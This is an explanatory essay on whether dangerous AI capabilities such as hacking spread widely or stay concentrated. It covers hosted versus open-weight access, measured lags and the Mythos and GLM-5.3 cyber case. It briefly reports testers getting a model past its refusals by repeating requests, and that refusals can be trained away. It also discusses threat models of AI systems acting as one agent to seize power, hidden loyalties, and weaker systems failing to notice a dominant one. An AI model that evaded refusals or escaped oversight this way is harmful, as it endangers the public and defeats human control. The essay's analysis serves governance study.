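# Will dangerous AI-enabled capabilities be open to everyone or held by a few?

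## What it means to use, control or own an AI capability

An AI capability is something a person or group can get done with an AI system, such as finding flaws in software or planning a laboratory experiment. Most capabilities are useful and some are dangerous, often the same ones. Two fears about the dangerous ones recur in the literature on AI governance. One is that they will spread so widely that almost anyone could cause mass death, for instance by building a biological weapon. The other is that they will stay with a few companies, governments or individuals, who could then rule everyone else. The first fear is a reason to restrict access, and the second is a reason to widen it. How far each is justified depends on what "open to everyone" and "held by a few" mean, and people use both phrases in several ways.

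### Where the two fears come from

Both fears are older than today's AI. Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer maker Sun Microsystems, described both in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), an essay for the magazine *Wired*.

Joy argued that the difficulty of building weapons of mass destruction had protected people in the twentieth century. Nuclear weapons required rare raw materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to require large-scale activity. He thought genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would remove these barriers, because individuals or small groups could use them with knowledge alone. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He thought self-replication made the danger worse, because an engineered organism can keep copying itself, whereas a bomb explodes only once.

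The essay's fear of narrow control came from a passage Joy had read in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He learned only on the next page that Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people, had written it. Joy condemned the crimes but saw some merit in the reasoning. Kaczynski supposes that machines can do all work better than people and that humans keep control of the machines. Ordinary people might then control a car or a personal computer, while a "tiny elite" ran the large systems. Kaczynski expected this elite to have better techniques for controlling the masses than earlier elites had, and to no longer need anyone else's labour. He thought a ruthless elite could kill everyone else, while a kind one might keep them in comfort, with about as much freedom as domestic animals.

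Joy's remedy was "relinquishment", meaning that societies would agree not to develop the most dangerous technologies. He admitted that inspectors would have to check compliance on an unprecedented scale, online as well as in laboratories, and that this would conflict with privacy and trade secrets. His remedy for wide access therefore required somebody to have a great deal of power to look into other people's affairs. Joy also thought a breakthrough in molecular assemblers, machines that build objects atom by atom, was quite likely within twenty years, but it did not happen. His claim that knowledge alone would be enough is his most doubtful premise, since somebody still has to obtain the materials and do the work.

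The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, gives a term for an extreme concentration of control. He defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and can effectively control the main features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that nothing could challenge, or even a moral code that everyone followed and enforced. The definition requires a single agency at the top but doesn't specify how many people share in its decisions, so rule by a few is only one kind of singleton, and a bad one.

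Bostrom saw real benefits in a good singleton, a world order with a single agency in charge. It could stop arms races that no state can safely quit on its own. He later developed this idea into the vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that some future inventions would devastate civilisation unless government became much stronger. The danger is that everything depends on one agency. When a state goes bad today, its people can emigrate, rivals can overtake or invade it, and better-run neighbours can inspire reform. None of this would work under a bad singleton, and Bostrom thought that surveillance and mind control could make it permanent. He judged it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form, partly because human organisation has grown from bands to chiefdoms to nation states and then to larger groupings. That trend is weak evidence, because it fits equally well with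 a world that settles into several large blocs.

The feared outcomes also differ. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes human extinction and the irreversible collapse of civilisation from permanent human disempowerment, in which humanity loses meaningful influence over its future and any realistic way of regaining it. Disempowerment can happen gradually, without a disaster, while people stay alive and even prosper. The definition concerns humanity as a whole, so rule by a few humans falls just outside it, although the loss would be much the same for everyone outside the ruling group.

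### Weights, computing power and the two ways to reach a model

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. Its developer starts with random values and adjusts them, using an enormous amount of text and other data, until the model's outputs are good. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy of the file and suitable hardware can run the model.

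The hardware matters as much as the file. Developers need computing power to train a model, and whoever runs it needs more each time it produces an answer. Most of that power comes from specialised chips, which few companies supply. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* reports that NVIDIA held 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors.

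Most people reach AI through hosted access, in which the weights stay on the provider's computers and users send requests over the internet. The provider can monitor what users do, refuse particular requests or withdraw the service. It can also sell the same model to different people on different terms. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that use the same model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users. Gangwar (2026) notes in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* that Mythos lacks those safeguards. Only authorised organisations can use Mythos, and they apply through verification programmes for security work and the life sciences.

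When a model's weights are in one place, governments can also restrict who uses it through the provider. In mid-June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using two earlier models in the same series, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic restored global access to Fable about two weeks later, after talks with officials. According to the commerce secretary, officials had worked in those talks to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests.

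The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model file, and anyone can download, run and modify it. Further training can remove the refusals that the developer put in, and nobody can recall the copies. Open weights are less than open source in the usual sense, because the public usually does not get what it would need to rebuild the model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Mozilla also describes a fuller release by a Swiss public consortium, which trained a national model on public supercomputers and published the weights, the data and the training code.

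### Who has what in December 2026

A few companies lead, and open-weight models follow some months behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka compared public models, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score on 3 December 2026. The best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the public frontier, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The delay between a capability's first appearance and its availability to a wider group is called a lag, and its spread is called diffusion. The lag varies by skill, and Barry measured a longer one for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. All these figures count from public releases. The leading companies also have stronger unreleased models, so open-weight models are further behind the true frontier,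 the most capable models in existence, than the published lags show, and outsiders cannot measure how much further.

### Five things "access" can mean

Calling a capability "accessible" may mean that people can hold the model, which is to have a copy of its weights. Holding a copy makes access permanent, because the holder does not depend on a provider's goodwill, even if the copy was stolen.

Having an AI capability may instead mean having permission to use it. A subscriber to Fable can use the model but has no copy of its weights. There are different levels of permission, as the split between Fable and Mythos shows, and the level matters most for dangerous capabilities. One user may be able to get help attacking a computer network while another user of the same weights cannot.

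Permission to use a model achieves little without effective use, which means being able to achieve the intended result. That takes skill, materials, money and computing power as well as the model. A novice and a trained virologist may read the same answer about a laboratory procedure, but only the virologist can carry it out. Researchers look at uplift, which is how much better someone performs a task with AI than with the other help they could get. A model that repeats what a textbook explains gives little uplift, however many people can open it.

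Adoption figures give a rough idea of how large the gap can be between being allowed to use AI and using it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems each week. In some countries over half the population used AI, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably below 10%. These figures count anyone who uses AI and don't measure how many could do anything difficult with it.

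Deciding what a model does for other people differs from using it, because those decisions affect every user at once rather than one user's work. A provider decides which requests the model refuses, who may have the version without safeguards, and how the model behaves when a user gives no instruction. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, a July 2026 essay about this kind of power, accepts that advanced systems could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, but objects that safety has become the reason for letting a handful of private companies decide who can work at the frontier.

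Last, somebody may own the gains. Part of the benefit of a capability goes to its users, who get work done for less than it is worth to them, and part goes to whoever collects the revenue, who may not be the developer. Hosting firms do a large business charging customers to use open-weight models that other companies trained. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such firm, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day by August 2026. That was twice the volume that OpenAI had handled in March through its interface for software developers.

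In practice, someone can have some of these five without the rest. A student can hold the weights of a model that no machine on campus can run. A biologist can use a model effectively under rules that other people wrote. The US officials who cut off Fable in June decided through export controls who could use it, without having to train a model or run a server.

### What "AI concentration" can mean

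The word "concentration" is also ambiguous. The AI researcher Richard Ngo had proposed describing the arrival of very powerful AI on a spectrum of concentration, from a single organisation in one country to many organisations and countries. Barnett (2024) replied in a forum post, *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*, agreeing that concentration matters a great deal but objecting that people use the word for three separate things.

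AI development is concentrated when a few companies or governments produce most of the leading models. One could measure this by the top developers' share of computing power, revenue or research breakthroughs. AI services are concentrated when few firms host models for the public. They can stay dispersed even if development is concentrated, because a few developers could license their models to many hosts. Control, in Barnett's sense, means directing AI systems and deciding which tasks they perform. It could range from the US president directing all the major systems to billions of people each giving their own instructions.

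Barnett judged in October 2024 that development was becoming concentrated, that there was moderately strong evidence of service provision consolidating, and that control looked more diffuse. Two people could therefore both be right if one called AI highly concentrated, meaning its developers, and the other called it decentralised, meaning its users.

A common worry is that all powerful AI systems might act together as one agent, with goals that conflict with human interests, and seize power. Barnett argued that this would require unified control of the systems, and that the dominance of a few developers does not provide it. He concluded that a single agent stronger than the rest of the world combined is less plausible as long as many users direct AI towards different ends and adjust models to suit themselves.

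Barnett's argument that control is diffuse depends on how much control users gain by directing a model. Users choose the tasks, but the developer shapes the dispositions that every copy of the model shares, and a fault or hidden loyalty in those dispositions would persist whatever tasks users chose. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* lists AI systems with specific loyalties as one way power could shift to a very small group almost instantly, along with someone seizing control of the systems by hacking, policy or force. Users' ability to adjust models is a better reason to think control is spread out, because it changes the model itself, but users of a hosted model can adjust only what the provider allows. Barnett is probably right that everyday direction is diffuse, but control over the limits on that direction does not seem to be.

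His three dimensions also leave out two of the five senses of access, namely whether people who are allowed to use a model can accomplish anything with it, and who ends up with the money.

### Three cases

The table applies the five senses to a popular chatbot that refuses dangerous requests, an open-weight model too large for a home computer, and a publicly traded company whose founder has a majority of the votes.

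| | Chatbot with a billion users | Large downloadable model | Public company with one decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the weights | One company | Anyone who downloads them | The company |
| Has permission to use it | Almost anyone, within limits | Anyone who accepts the licence | Whoever the company accepts |
| Can use it effectively | Many people, for ordinary tasks | Owners of large servers, and customers of hosting firms | Depends on the product |
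| Decides for others | The company, subject to its government | Each host, for its own customers | One person |
| Owns the gains | The company's investors, and users through cheap help | Hosts and users, and the developer in part | Many shareholders |

The chatbot is about as open as a technology can be by number of users, but control over it may be among the most closed, since a few dozen employees could change what it refuses for a billion people in an afternoon. While the refusals hold, they address the fear of wide access by keeping a dangerous capability from most of those users. They also bear on the fear of control by a few, because the company, or a government pressuring it, could use the same mechanism to withhold help with anything else. The dangerous capability remains in the weights, available to the company's staff and to outsiders it approves.

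Raschka's catalogue lists Amazon Ergo, the downloadable model, at 1.1 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the file takes up 1.1 terabytes, and a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory could hold less than 3% of it. Engineers can compress the weights to half a byte each, with some loss of quality, which reduces the model to about 550 gigabytes. It then fits on a single server with eight 80-gigabyte data-centre chips, which a mid-sized company could buy or rent.

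Serving an open-weight model to the public takes a data centre, but running one copy does not. If a million people want a capable assistant independent of any big company, the hardware is a serious obstacle, and in practice they will become customers of a host. A small, well-funded group that wants to misuse the model may need only one server. The need for computing power therefore limits widespread independent use more than it stops a determined attacker, which is nearly the opposite of what a barrier should do. Hosts can refuse dangerous requests, but they cannot control a group that runs its own copy. Open weights also do not spread the ability to build the next model, because training takes far more computing power and usually a data recipe that the developer has not released.

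In a public company, the people who own most of the shares may not control its decisions. If a firm has 100 shares, its founder might own 10 with ten votes each, while the public owns 90 with one vote each. The founder then has 100 of the 190 votes, or 53%, and wins every ordinary vote, while the public receives 90% of any dividend. Meta and Alphabet have both issued shares with ten votes each. If such a firm owned a frontier model, its gains could reach millions of savers through pension funds while one person decided what the model did and for whom. Broad shareholding would ease concerns about who gets rich, though only for people who own shares, and would do almost nothing to address concerns about who rules.

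A capability can be open to everyone in one sense and held by a few in another, and access can differ between two skills of the same model. The discovery of software flaws in December 2026 is an example. Anyone could ask a leading hosted model for help with ordinary programming, but only approved organisations could use Anthropic's strongest public model without its cybersecurity safeguards. Anyone with a large enough server could also run an open-weight model that matched the best closed models of about six or seven months earlier, and remove its refusals. Whether that counts as "open to everyone" depends on whether the capability that matters is the newest one or the older one available in open-weight models.

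It also follows that both fears could come true at once, or neither could. Extreme power concentration, in which a very small group makes the important decisions about the future and nobody can check it, could exist even while millions of people have the means to build a terrible weapon. A government might even use the weapon as its reason for taking such power. Equally, a capability could be widely used in a form that does little harm, under rules that many people help set.

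## How AI capabilities spread after they first appear

A new AI capability usually appears first in a model that one company has spent a lot of money to train. Others can then get it by waiting until training is cheap enough for them, building a rival model independently, training a model on the first one's answers, stealing the weights, or downloading published weights. The company can keep its own weights private and protect them from theft, but it cannot stop training costs from falling or competitors from making the same discovery. Restricting a dangerous model can therefore usually delay the spread of the capability but not prevent it.

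### Falling training costs

The cost of training a model to a given level of performance has fallen very fast. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) gives the example of image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Training one to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

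Two trends drove the price down. The computation a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the computation needed for image recognition about every nine months. Over four years, the hardware trend makes training four times cheaper and the algorithmic trend about 40 times cheaper. Together they give a 160-fold fall, close to the actual 200-fold fall.

Pilz and colleagues divide the consequences into two effects. The access effect is that more people can reach a given level of performance. A student with $5 in 2021 could train a classifier that had cost $1,000 to train in 2017. The performance effect is that the same money buys a better model. A laboratory with $1,000 in 2021 could afford the equivalent of 200 times as much training as in 2017, so it could train a much more accurate classifier than the student's, at least until accuracy could improve no further.

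Together these effects let a capability spread while the biggest spenders stay ahead. A 200-fold fall in four years means the cost halves about every six months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would reach each new level about 21 months after the leader, and one with a hundredth would reach it about three and a half years after. These delays stay the same as long as the budgets don't change.

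In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the time between a capability's discovery and its wider spread a "critical period". Governments can use this period to prepare, and the leading developer can use its better model to build defences, for instance by finding software flaws before others can exploit them with weaker models. These defences may fail against offence-dominant capabilities, where attacking is cheaper or easier than defending. Biology could be an example, since even a very good protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model.

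The account makes three simplifying assumptions that are not quite true: budgets stay constant, everyone gets new methods at the same time, and people use only models they have trained themselves. Large companies have raised their spending faster than others and keep some of their methods secret, which lengthens the delay. Most people use or download somebody else's model, which shortens it. The leader's advantage can also run out. Computers have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget improves them almost not at all. Some dangerous tasks may be similar, because an attacker who can already do enough damage has little use for a better model.

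### Rivals, distillation and theft

Competitors often reach the same capability by themselves. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, and gave it only to selected partners. OpenAI was reportedly about six months behind, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days after the announcement. The research organisation Epoch AI noted in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* that people had found the two models about equal on a range of hacking benchmarks. By late June a specialised version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was ahead of Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Anthropic's restrictions could not have slowed this progress, because OpenAI did not need Anthropic's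 model.

A developer with fewer resources can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation. The developer sends the stronger model many questions through its ordinary hosted service, records the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones, without needing the stronger model's weights. The provider can look for suspicious accounts and close them, or limit who may use its best model, but anyone who can use a model can collect some of its outputs.

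The White House and Anthropic have both accused Chinese developers of distilling American models. A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 argued that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" and only appear comparable on selected benchmarks. Lebovic (2026) replied the next day, in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, that this had been true a few months earlier but was no longer consistently true. His counterexample was the hacking ability of GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

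Something besides falling costs seems to be helping smaller developers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about eleven times as much computation to train GPT-5 as the Chinese company Moonshot used for its open-weight model Kimi K2.5. Kimi came within two points of GPT-5's score on Epoch's general index less than six months later. If algorithms for language had improved only as fast as those for image recognition, an elevenfold gap would have taken more than two and a half years to close. Falling costs clearly leave much unexplained, although the GPT-5 estimate is speculative, language algorithms may well improve faster than those for image recognition, and none of this proves that Moonshot distilled another developer's model.

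Theft would be the fastest way for capabilities to spread. A thief who copied a model's weights would have the model immediately, even if the company had never released it, and could train it to stop refusing requests. Heim and Pilz want governments to encourage or require developers to protect their models against leaks and theft. Figures for how long capabilities take to spread can't account for theft, because a successful thief has every reason to keep it secret.

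### Why nobody can recall published weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, others can use the model without paying to train it. The developer, however, can no longer monitor how people use the model, ban users or withdraw the service, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Each copy works without contacting the developer, and anyone who has one can make more. If the developer later discovers that the model can do something dangerous, it can publish a safer version, close the download page or change the licence, but people can still use the copies they already have.

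People can sometimes get past a published model's refusals without training it further. When the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got it to comply by repeating the request a few times.

This permanence also has benefits. A company can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending data to anyone, adapt it to its work, and know that no provider will change it or switch it off. The hardware needed for a given level of performance also shrinks over time. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that fit on consumer graphics chips match the performance of frontier models within a year.

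### How long the lag is

Researchers measure the lag between closed and open-weight models by finding an older closed model that performs about as well as the best open-weight one and counting the months between their releases. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one score, and has a separate index for cyber skills. AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) each run their own hacking tests, and CAISI's results appear in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) reviews the published evidence on how well AI systems find and fix software flaws.

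| Source | Date | What they compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability, 2023 to 2025 | About 3 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 on a stricter rule |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall and on cyber skills | About 6 overall, 4 on cyber |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6 to 7 |
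| Lbath and colleagues | November 2026 | Twelve security benchmarks | About 8 |
| Lbath and colleagues | November 2026 | Finding real software flaws without human help | About 10, or 14 at expert accuracy |

Some of the variation comes from the rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another. Epoch AI's scores are uncertain, so for its May 2026 figure it recalculated the index many times, each time from a random sample of the benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When it instead required the best estimate of the open-weight model's score to be higher, the estimated lag rose from four months to six.

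For the October 2025 figure, Epoch AI also counted a model as having caught up when the difference was not statistically significant. On average, open-weight models took 3.5 months to catch up, and the 90% confidence interval ran from 1.1 months to 5.3, but individual cases varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was for a time on par with the best closed model. The later figure of four months falls within the earlier confidence interval, and Epoch AI changed its method between the two estimates, so they do not show that the gap widened.

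The choice of benchmarks affects the measured gap between open and closed models at least as much. When a benchmark's questions are public, developers can train on them or on close imitations, deliberately or by accident. A 2026 comparison covered nine benchmarks with public questions and eight with private ones. It measured the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open-weight model doing so. Open-weight models were roughly four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. The private figure may be too high, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open-weight models through outside hosting firms, and a faulty set-up there can lower the scores. Still, Epoch AI warns that its own index may understate the gap because of training on benchmark questions.

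AISI's range of four to seven months comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well in June 2026 as the best models of February. AISI also simulated attacks on company networks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In these simulations, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. The simulations also don't distinguish between a model that stalls because it cannot break into the next machine and one that stalls because it cannot keep a long plan going.

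It is unclear whether hacking skills spread more slowly than others. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier on cyber skills than overall, while Epoch AI's figures, which cover different models and months, show a larger lag on cyber skills than overall. It is also unclear whether the lag is shrinking or growing. AISI found that it had narrowed from the six to ten months seen through most of 2025, but the comparison of seventeen benchmarks found that it had been growing since January 2025.

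The longest lags in the table come from a different kind of evidence. Lbath and colleagues looked for the first documented case of an AI system finding real flaws in real software without human help. A closed system did this in June 2025, with most of its reports correct, and a system built on the open-weight Kimi K2.5 followed in April 2026. These lags are upper limits, because a case counts only after somebody has used a model this way and written about it. The 14-month lag for expert accuracy is also uncertain, because it runs from a single report about a system for Android apps to a single report about one production code base. Without the earliest report at either end, the lag could be as short as five months, or no open-weight system may have reached expert accuracy yet.

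A lag in months also doesn't show how large the difference in ability is. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's later model, Kimi K3, on ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Kimi K3 scored 32%, according to CAISI, ahead of GLM-5.2. The leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Closed models had made an unusually large jump in April, so even a few months' lag left a wide gap.

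### Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3

That jump began with Mythos Preview, which is also the clearest recent case of a company holding back a dangerous capability while others caught up. After finding a flaw in a program, an attacker still has to write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something the program should not allow. Anthropic's researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that this second stage worried them most. Mythos Preview could turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and combine those into a complete one.

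Anthropic therefore shared the model through Project Glasswing with selected organisations, which used it to find dangerous flaws before attackers did. CFR lists Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorgan Chase among the members, but not OpenAI. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes this as differential access, meaning that some users get a capability that others do not.

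Tests by other organisations supported Anthropic's description of the model. A version that the partners also received completed AISI's 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. Lbath and colleagues report that independent firms assessed 1,752 of the model's findings and confirmed 90.6%. Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 scored similarly on many benchmarks and that its launch had caused no catastrophe. Axios added that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without such a model.

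The general public got access to a model of the same class about two months later, on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. A week later Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that security researchers worried that advanced hacking was becoming much cheaper and more accessible, although CAISI put GLM-5.2's cyber skills at the level AI had reached in February, before Mythos Preview.

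Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The company had trained the model specifically to find flaws, by letting it practise in controlled environments, and considered it capable enough that it withheld the weights for two weeks while selected security partners used it. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, which was higher than Fable 5's score. Z.ai presented the launch as a challenge to Anthropic's approach. According to the reporters Baptista and Chen, it argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too.

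After the two weeks, Z.ai published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and pass on the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives its size as 320 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 320 gigabytes, which fits on a single server with eight 80-gigabyte chips. Z.ai had also added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, but anyone running a private copy can leave them out.

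Lbath and colleagues cite the most direct comparison with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic ran. On a benchmark of flaws in browser engines, GLM-5.3 developed a complete exploit in 12% of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%. If each model made 410 attempts, that is about 49 successes against 57, a difference that could be due to chance. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but it had little to gain commercially from reporting that a free download nearly equalled its restricted model.

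The open-weight model GLM-5.3 had probably caught up on one important kind of exploit while still trailing in hacking more broadly. Lbath and colleagues report that CAISI placed it about four months behind the US frontier, which is consistent with a near-tie. On Epoch AI's cyber index, however, it scored at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, in about January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

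The amount of time the restriction gave defenders depends on the starting date. Glasswing's partners had Mythos Preview for nearly five months before anyone could download GLM-5.3, but the gap between Fable 5 and GLM-5.3 was less than three months. Defenders did not fix most of the flaws in that time. By November, according to Lbath and colleagues, outside maintainers had fixed 25% of the AI-found flaws that Anthropic reported after a security firm reviewed them, and 5% of those it reported directly. Companies that scanned their own code did much better, and three of them shipped many times more fixes than before.

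### From a test score to a successful attack

The 10- and 14-month lags run from one documented use on real software to another. The other lags start on the day a company announced or released a model, so they leave out any time the leading company had its model to itself before that.

The scores also overstate what a person who downloads a model can do with it. AISI's simulated networks have no defenders who respond to an intrusion, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. A real attacker also has to choose a target and avoid getting caught. But some of the remaining work is now cheap. Developers often publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update, and the fix reveals where the flaw is. Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes for Firefox into working exploits for six releases, for about $1,000 each.

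Public records show that more people are finding security flaws. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 newly disclosed vulnerabilities from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The number of distinct people and groups credited with finding them rose from 3,987 to 10,326, and 70% of the credits went to finders who had not been credited before. This is consistent with AI enabling more people to find vulnerabilities, although few of the records name the tool the finder used.

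The same records do not yet show faster attacks. For flaws that attackers exploited soon after disclosure, the median time until the US government listed them as exploited has stayed between two and five days every year since 2022. No source attributes a measurable share of break-ins to AI agents either. Lbath and colleagues suggest that defenders may be keeping up with a larger number of more serious flaws, or that attackers may not yet be using these systems at scale. The records are not enough to determine which explanation is right. A third possibility is that some attackers are using these systems in ways that the catalogues miss, since the government lists a flaw only when there is reliable evidence that somebody has exploited it.

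## What could keep the strongest capabilities in a few hands

Open-weight models have been catching up with closed ones within months, so a company that leads today cannot expect to have a capability to itself for long. The strongest capabilities could still stay in a few hands if hardly anyone can afford to build the next model, or if a few months' head start becomes much more valuable than it is now. Plenty of evidence shows that building a leading model is expensive. The argument about head starts depends on a forecast that AI will speed up its own development, and in November 2026 an outside evaluator published evidence on this from inside a leading company.

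### The barriers to catching up

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $130.65 billion on data centres in the first quarter of 2026, 71% more than a year earlier, West (2026) told the US Senate's banking committee. They expected to spend about $700 billion that year. According to Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026), data centres could need investment of 3.6% of GDP every year through 2032. Few companies, or even governments, can raise that much money. A single competitive model costs less than these totals suggest, because the same data centres also serve cloud customers and everyone who uses existing models. Moonshot came close to GPT-5's performance with perhaps an eleventh of the computation.

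The leading companies can also fund part of their growth from sales. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, put frontier companies' revenue growth, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and an annualised 8 times in early 2026. More revenue buys more computing power, which helps to make the next model better and easier to sell. A newcomer has to persuade investors to fund its growth until it has paying customers.

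Money does not guarantee access to chips, since NVIDIA sells most of them and TSMC makes nearly all the advanced ones. Xu, in *多空头激辩*, summarises a debate in which Dan Ives, a Wall Street analyst known for his optimism about technology, put demand for chips at fifteen times supply. Such a high ratio supports his case for buying chip companies' shares, but even a much milder shortage would favour established customers. Chips also limit what people can do with a finished model. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, guesses that AI companies run their models with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as members of the public do. Two groups with the same model could therefore get very different amounts of work out of it.

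The chips need a lot of electricity in one place. If each chip, with its share of the cooling, draws 1.5 kilowatts, then 100,000 of them need 150 megawatts around the clock. A new power line or power station can take years to build, whatever the customer offers to pay. The delay favours companies that already have connected sites, but it also slows the leaders, and a newcomer could avoid it by building in a country with spare power.

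Private data is harder to buy than any of these. A developer learns from its users where its model fails, and a hospital group or an engine maker may hold records that nobody else has. In one market scenario in Gahntz's *Who Wins AI?* (2026), each generation of models requires more proprietary data, computing power and capital than the last. Research know-how is a similar barrier, because a company that knows which expensive experiments failed can avoid repeating them.

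A company can also choose not to release a model. Competitors then cannot distil it, because they never see its answers, and they cannot use it in their own research, while the company's staff can. But the company gives up the revenue from selling access, which currently helps pay for chips. Withholding a model would be more attractive if AI became so good at research that an hour of computing was worth more in the company's own laboratory than to a paying customer.

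Keeping models internal also hides how far ahead the leader is. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when the data include the internal models.

### Cotra's argument about a short lead

In *Could a company overpower nations?* (June 2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra described how a small lead might turn into an overwhelming one. Cotra started by noting that the leading companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had been within a few months of each other for a couple of years, and that users could swap ChatGPT for Claude without noticing much difference.

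Cotra then supposes that AI enormously speeds up AI research. Better systems would make discoveries faster, and those discoveries would produce still better systems. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that in some economic models, if AI agents automate the research, many years of progress at the current rate would happen within months. A company that was a few months ahead when this began would still be a few months ahead, but it could make far more progress in those months than before.

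The last premise is Cotra's expectation that people will need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Software developers already use AI to find and patch flaws quickly, and auditors may need it to spot fraud at high speed and volume. If one company's system, such as Claude, were far stronger than all others, the weaker systems might fail to stop it or even to notice what it was doing. People might then have to rely entirely on that same system to protect them from it.

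Cotra concludes that the leading company would have more power than any private company should have. It could sell protection to a government that had no alternative, or keep the system for itself and quickly develop weapons that threatened even the US military. She says only that there is "a good chance" of such a lead, and that much depends on how fast AI improves. Linch, a commenter on Cotra's essay, thought it much more likely that the government would partly or fully nationalise the companies first. Control of the capability would then still be concentrated, but in government officials.

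The premise about closeness is well supported, at least for public models, and there is now some evidence for the premise about speed. The premise about defence has the least support, because nobody has seen a gap as large as the one Cotra describes, and a large advantage in research may not bring an equally large advantage in attack.

### What a four-month lead is worth

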